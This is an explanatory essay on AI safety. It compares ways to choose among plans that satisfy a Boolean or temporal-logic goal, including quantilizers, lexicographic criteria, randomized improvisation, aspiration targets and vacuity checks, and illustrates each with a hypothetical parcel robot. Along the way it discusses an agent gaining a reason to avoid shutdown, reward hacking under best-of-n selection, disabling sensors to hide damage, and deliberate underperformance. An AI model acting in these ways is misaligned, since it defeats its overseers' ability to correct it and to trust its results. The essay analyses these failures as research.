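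The comparison also has to start at the right time. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. If the comparison restarts at every step, then once the door is open, the vase would break by default, and the robot has no incentive to close the door. They recommend comparing with a robot that has done nothing since the beginning, and so never opened the door.

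Their experiments end when the agent reaches its goal, so they do not test an agent that keeps acting afterwards. In principle, the extra reward should help there too. After the delivery, nothing else in the robot's reward depends on what it does, so even a small β would make it avoid blocking the fire door if blocking it made some later task harder.

But the same reward could give the robot a reason to avoid shutdown after finishing its task, which "F delivered" alone does not. Suppose people switch the robot off once it has delivered the parcel. If it had done nothing, they would have left it on, and it could still do all the later tasks. If the robot's model of the building includes its own off switch, the comparison with doing nothing includes this loss.

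## Rules for choosing among satisfying behaviours

The reward for future tasks is one way to break ties between plans that satisfy a formula. Defenders and critics of Boolean goals can both accept that a designer should break these ties deliberately, because otherwise the search order or habits left over from training will determine which plan the robot follows. Researchers have proposed several rules for this, each of which can keep the parcel robot away from some bad plans in some settings but has its own flaw.

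### The cheapest of the most reliable policies

Voloshin and colleagues take the policies with the highest satisfaction probability and choose the one with the lowest value of

J + λg.

J is the agent's average cost before it settles into a permanent pattern of behaviour, g is its average cost per step from then on, and λ sets how much the permanent pattern counts. For the parcel robot, J mainly covers the delivery, and g covers what it does afterwards. Suppose moving has a higher cost than standing still. With a large λ, Careful beats Wanderer, because a parked robot has a low g. With λ at 0, the cost of roaming forever isn't counted, and Wanderer also avoids the cost of the trip to the parking place.

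Their planner works in four steps:

1. It pairs each state of the world with a state of the formula's automaton and finds the regions in which the agent can stay for ever while returning again and again to an accepting state. It discards any action that risks leaving such a region.
2. In each region, it finds the cheapest pattern of behaviour that keeps returning to an accepting state.
3. It finds the cheapest route from the start to these regions, among the routes most likely to arrive.
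4. It joins the route to the pattern.

A second criterion can make a large difference even in a simple world. In *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) ran a standard planning tool on a slippery version of FrozenLake. The tool's policy had the highest possible chance of reaching the goal but took 345 steps on average, while an equally reliable policy took 34. Their method keeps only the actions that some optimal policy uses, then minimises the number of steps.

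For the parcel robot, however, putting probability first selects Guarded, because no other plan is as reliable. Even a penalty of a million for locking the corridor would not change the choice.

If the designer instead admits every plan above 0.95, all five qualify and the one with the lowest cost is chosen, so the result depends on what the cost measures. If the quickest way to the addressee knocks over the vase, a cost in time, energy or effort favours Hasty. A cost for broken vases would favour Careful. But Voloshin and colleagues average J and g over successful runs only, so a vase that the robot breaks on a failed delivery would not count.

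Choosing the behaviour that takes the least effort can also favour vacuous satisfaction. A clause of the form "if this happens, do that" requires action only when the condition arises, so preventing the condition is often the easiest way to satisfy it. If the help-desk robot can satisfy its formula with certainty either by answering every call or by unplugging the telephone, unplugging takes far less effort. In Bacchiani's FrozenLake experiment, both routes took eight moves. If the reset square had been slightly further away, a planner that minimised moves would have chosen the route that never triggers the reset clause.

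Tasks that never end have a related problem. Voloshin and colleagues describe a region in which one loop costs 4 per step but misses the accepting state, while acting at random costs about 5 and reaches it. The best policy they can offer follows the loop almost all the time and leaves it with a tiny probability. It still reaches the accepting state infinitely often, but the gaps between visits grow as that probability shrinks. Their example robot, which walks between the office and the coffee room, may take exponentially long to finish one round. They suggest adding time limits to the formula or using a cost that favours quick returns.

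### Several criteria in order of priority

A designer who worries about Guarded can put safety ahead of success. Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2021), in *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers*, describe a learner that first maximizes the probability of satisfying a safety formula, then the probability of completing the task, and finally an ordinary reward. They warn that merging safety and task into one formula can make the agent much less safe. Suppose one policy delivers safely in 60 per cent of runs and breaks something in the rest, while another delivers safely in 50 per cent and never breaks anything. The merged formula favours the first policy because it counts harmless and harmful failures the same.

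Suppose the safety formula forbids breaking the vase, blocking the fire door and locking the corridor, and Careful never does any of these. The robot then prefers Careful to Guarded. But if Careful has even a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the vase, never leaving the charging point is safer, so under strict priority the robot delivers nothing. Requiring a safety probability of at least, say, 0.999 would avoid this.

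*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) allows a list of costs, each of which decides only between policies that tie on all the costs above it. Some costs add up over the run, while others count only the worst single step. A worst-step cost suits dangers where one bad moment is enough, but it doesn't count lesser harms that follow. If breaking the vase costs 10 and blocking the door costs 4, a robot that has broken the vase can block the door at no extra cost, unless a cost further down the list covers it. The robot may also circle forever without reaching its goal, since repeating low-cost steps never raises the maximum. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by limiting the number of steps. Their method considers only policies that satisfy the formula with probability 1, so none of the parcel robot's five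 plans would qualify.

Strict priority is awkward for neural networks, which usually learn from a single number. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds the ordinary reward to λ times a score that approximates satisfaction probability. The paper proves that the sum respects strict priority if λ is larger than the range of the total reward divided by the gap between the best score and the next best. For the parcel robot, the gap is 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02, so if the total reward lies between 0 and 1, any λ above 50 is enough.

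One more round of checking always raises the broomstick's chance of success slightly, so there is no such gap and no finite λ enforces strict priority. This helps here, because with a finite λ and a fixed penalty per bucket, the broomstick eventually stops pouring.

Training can also have the opposite problem, where the agent neglects the formula. In one of Shah and colleagues' test worlds, the agent earned a reward for visiting small purple patches, while the formula required it to tour a red, a green and a yellow region repeatedly and avoid a blue one. The agent earned nothing for the formula until it had completed a tour, and it learned to collect the purple reward and ignore the formula. Rewarding partial progress through the tour corrected this.

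### Choosing at random

*Control Improvisation* (Fremont, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) studies programs that must behave unpredictably while meeting constraints, such as a program that improvises jazz. Every output must satisfy a hard constraint, and must satisfy a soft one with probability at least 1 − ε. The designer also sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each permitted output. Setting either limit to 1/N, where N is the number of permitted outputs, makes the choice uniform.

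In one example, the outputs are strings of three binary digits with no two 1s in a row, which leaves 000, 001, 010, 100 and 101. The soft constraint is to differ from 001 in at most one place, which only 000, 001 and 101 do. If every output must satisfy the soft constraint and none may have a probability above one quarter, the task is impossible, because the probabilities of these three strings add up to at most three quarters. The task becomes possible if the program may break the soft constraint a quarter of the time.

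The parcel robot has the same problem. Suppose its five plans are the permitted outputs and the soft constraint is to leave the building undisturbed, which only the Careful plan does. If no plan may have a probability above one quarter, the robot must disturb the building with a probability of at least three quarters. Forced variety is harmful when good plans are scarce, but it suits a security robot whose route should be hard to predict. For such cases, *Reactive Control Improvisation* (2018) requires the constraints to hold against every possible opponent.

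A uniform choice also depends on how the designer divides up the plans. For example, listing 20 routes for Wanderer reduced Careful's share. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (2022) describes a method that can require variety in an attribute of the behaviour, so that 20 similar routes don't necessarily get 20 shares, but the designer has to choose the attribute.

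### Filtering behaviour that people already trust

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer avoids counting plans by starting from a base distribution, such as how often people would take each action in the agent's place. It keeps the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution, then picks among them in proportion to their original probabilities. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the main result that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The expected harm from relying on a quantilizer that keeps the top tenth is therefore at most ten times that from relying on the base distribution, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduces Taylor's work.

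With a Boolean goal, the natural choice is to keep exactly the runs that succeed. The probability of harm is then

P(harm given success) = P(harm and success) / P(success) ≤ P(harm) / P(success),

because harm and success together cannot be more likely than harm alone. If people cause harm in 0.1 per cent of runs and succeed in 10 per cent, the filtered agent causes harm in at most 1 per cent. It reaches that figure only if every harmful run is also a success. If harm and success are unrelated, the rate stays at 0.1 per cent.

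The guarantee weakens as success becomes rarer. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the bound rises to 10 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it rises to 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. The rule therefore offers least protection on tasks that people can hardly do, and those may be the tasks where they most want a capable agent.

The next table keeps the base rates at 10 per cent for success and 0.1 per cent for harm, and varies q.

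| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of success | Upper bound on harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 100% | 1% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% |

Reducing q from 10 to 1 per cent doesn't raise the success rate, since every run the quantilizer keeps at 10 per cent already succeeds. At 1 per cent, the quantilizer has to discard nine in ten of those successes. Carey's definition lets it order ties arbitrarily, so in the worst case it keeps all the harmful successes.

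Suppose human couriers deliver the parcel in 97 per cent of attempts, break a vase in 1 per cent and lock the corridor in 0.01 per cent. A robot that filters their behaviour by success breaks a vase in at most about 1.03 per cent of deliveries and locks the corridor in at most about 0.0103 per cent. The probability maximizer locks the corridor every time. But the filtered robot keeps most of the couriers' bad habits, and it never uses a plan that no courier would.

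The same bound covers false labels, which extra clauses could not fix. Suppose "success" for a cleaning robot means only that its camera sees no rubbish. If people often pass this test by cleaning and hardly ever point the camera at the ceiling, the filtered robot will rarely point it there either.

The robot also needs to know, before it acts, which runs will succeed. If it has no reliable model and keeps trying until it succeeds, it needs ten attempts on average at a 10 per cent success rate. If the attempts are independent and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, it expects 0.01 harmful attempts per success, so the average equals the upper bound.

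Language models can filter more easily, because they can produce several answers and discard most of them. In best-of-n selection, a program draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the chance of finding a rare exploit this way depends on the exploit's original probability and the number of draws. If the score is only pass or fail and the program breaks ties at random, any passing answer it returns comes from the filtered distribution. Drawing more answers then makes a pass more likely without making a passing answer more likely to be harmful.

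When candidates are chosen by a graded score, drawing more of them can do harm. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that selecting from more candidate robot actions increasingly favoured those with overestimated scores. Spreading the choice over several high scorers reduced the problem, but spreading it too widely lost most of the benefit of selection. Selection does not always increase cheating. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a selector model chose among candidate actions at each turn. A judge found reward hacking in only 17 of 2,300 passing attempts, with no significant increase from selection, though the agents rarely cheated even without it.

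Training on pass/fail rewards would give the same guarantee if it produced Dymetman's filtered model, which is the original model conditioned on success. The guarantee is lost if the trained model gives only one passing answer, because that answer may be a harmful one that the original model rarely gave.

Repeated choices also weaken the bound, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an agent makes ten decisions and keeps the better half of the options each time, a particular sequence can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. Keeping the better half of complete runs at most doubles that sequence's probability. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

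Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a car between two hills earned points for being far to the right, so a learner that maximized the points stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. The quantilizers did better than the maximizer on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human examples on a task with a hopping robot, but did somewhat worse on the other two. *MONA* (2025) points out that choosing the base and the fraction is also difficult, and that a policy's distance from a trusted one is not directly connected to how dangerous it is.

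### Aiming at a target

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give the agent a range of acceptable average results, which they call an aspiration. With a single measure, such as the probability of delivery, their algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent calculates the lowest and highest average result it could still achieve from each state, and after each action.
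2. In its present state, it picks an action by any criterion the designer likes.
3. It shifts the target range to fit what that action can achieve, and shrinks it if necessary.
4. If the new range is too high, the agent also picks an action with lower results, and if it is too low, one with higher results. It chooses between the two actions at random, with probabilities that keep the average inside the original range and favour the freely chosen action as much as possible.
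5. After acting, it fits the range to what it can achieve from the new state and repeats the process.

Suppose the robot's target range for the probability of delivery is 0.90 to 0.95. The probability is 0.99 if it takes the lift and 0.80 if it takes the stairs. If the robot's free choice is the lift, it takes the lift about 79 per cent of the time and the stairs otherwise, for an average of 0.95.

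A satisficer has only a lower limit, so its range extends up to the highest achievable value. Dima and colleagues explain that their agent can start with the same range, but as the algorithm shifts and shrinks it, the upper end can fall below the best result available. The agent then avoids maximizing where a satisficer might maximize. Their algorithm does not include quantilizers as a special case either, since those give some probability to every result above a threshold.

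The new fault is that the agent may deliberately do worse than it could. The robot takes the unreliable stairs one time in five only to keep its average success rate down. If both routes were certain to succeed, it would sometimes have to withhold the parcel. Overshooting is a real error for a quantity such as room temperature, but few people want a parcel to arrive no more than 95 per cent of the time.

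With several measures, the designer can set a minimum probability for each good event and a maximum for each bad one. For example, the robot might have to deliver with probability at least 0.95 while keeping the probabilities of a broken vase, a blocked door and a locked corridor each below 0.01. This rules out following Hasty, Wanderer or Guarded on every delivery. Hoarder remains acceptable until somebody adds a limit on taking other people's parcels. Because the limits apply to averages, the robot could still follow Hasty on one delivery in 200.

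Safety criteria can guide the free choice of action in the second step. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that stay close to a default policy, or that keep the agent out of positions from which it could make the future very unpredictable. They recommend that the agent choose at random, with better-scoring actions more likely, rather than minimise these measures outright, because optimisation has its own unintended consequences. The algorithm assumes that the agent knows all the transition probabilities and never returns to an earlier state.

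### Demanding more than the formula

A designer can also exclude bad plans by strengthening the specification. Adding "G not broken" excludes Hasty, but somebody has to think of each clause, and a permanent clause can give the robot a condition it must protect indefinitely. *Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems* (2017) proposes an extra requirement that a program can derive from the formula, and *Vacuity in synthesis* (Bloem, Chockler and colleagues, 2021) develops the idea.

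A system that answers all the time satisfies G(request → F answer) vacuously, because it also satisfies the stricter formula GF answer. For each such stricter formula, the method requires the system to have at least one run that violates it, in this case a run in which the answers eventually stop.

A single such run is a weak requirement, so Bloem and colleagues also compare systems that already meet it. They count one system as less vacuous than another if it breaks the stricter formulas in response to all the same inputs and at least one more. Their program can then search repeatedly for a less vacuous system.

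They tested the method on three arbiters, devices that share a resource between two clients. They removed some clauses from each complete specification and ran the program on what was left. In all three cases, it produced a system that also satisfied the missing clauses, after one to four rounds of improvement. This is encouraging, but the missing clauses all restricted unnecessary grants of the resource, which is the sort of behaviour the method discourages.

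For some formulas, the search for the least vacuous system has no end. Suppose a formula requires an answer only if a request continues for ever. A system that waits longer before answering is less vacuous, because it avoids answering more of the requests that turn out to be temporary. Since a system can always wait one step longer, preferring less vacuous systems leads to ever longer delays.

The method rules out none of the parcel robot's five plans. Replacing "delivered" with "false" in "F delivered" gives a formula that no run can satisfy, so all five count as non-vacuous. The method helps only a little at the help desk, because Bloem and colleagues assume that the system cannot prevent requests, and this robot can. If the designer demands at least one possible run with a request, the robot must not unplug the telephone at the start, but it may unplug it after answering one call. For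 the cleaning robot, the same demand would require a possible run in which it spills something.

Designers could also grade how well a behaviour satisfies the formula, but the specification would then no longer be Boolean.

### Does a second criterion bring the pressure back?

A second criterion can restore the pressure to optimise that the Boolean goal removed. If the designer admits every plan above 0.95 and then maximises the number of parcels, Hoarder ranks first again. A penalty can have the same effect. A robot that minimises the chance that anyone breaks the vase this year has a reason to lock it away or keep people out of the room. If the penalty covers only damage the robot itself causes, Careful already scores zero, and extra effort cannot improve on that. The pressure returns when the agent can always improve slightly on the new criterion, or can improve only by extreme means.

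Defenders of Boolean goals can answer that the designer is free to choose a modest criterion, because it only has to choose among plans that already succeed. Once all five parcel plans passed, any positive penalty for disturbances was enough to select Careful. The designer could also cap the penalty instead of minimising it, or avoid ranking the successful plans by filtering a trusted base.

Critics can reply that an agent with a threshold on success and a cost to minimise is still an optimizer. Lowering the threshold gives it more plans to search, and so more chances to exploit a mistake in the cost. Suppose the building's sensors measure disturbances. A plan that disables the sensors and then breaks the vase would tie with Careful, and would beat it if the sensors sometimes gave false alarms. Picking the lowest cost carries the same danger as picking the highest score, which the calculation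 with the imperfect proxy showed.

The two sides also disagree about whether needing a second criterion means the loophole view is right. Critics can say it does, because if the robot spares the vase only when the designer adds a penalty, a clause or a trusted base, the safety comes from that addition. Defenders can answer that they never expected "F delivered" to protect the vase. A reward per parcel needs the same addition, and it also gives the robot a reason to take 39 more parcels.

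The parcel example supports the critics about damage, because none of these rules reliably excludes Hasty without some information about vases. It also supports the defenders about excess, since making the goal Boolean is enough to remove Hoarder's advantage. The rules differ in where they get the information about vases. A cost, a safety clause or a limit on bad events protects the vase only if the designer has thought of it, but filtering the couriers' behaviour can protect a vase that nobody has mentioned, because the couriers already walk round it.
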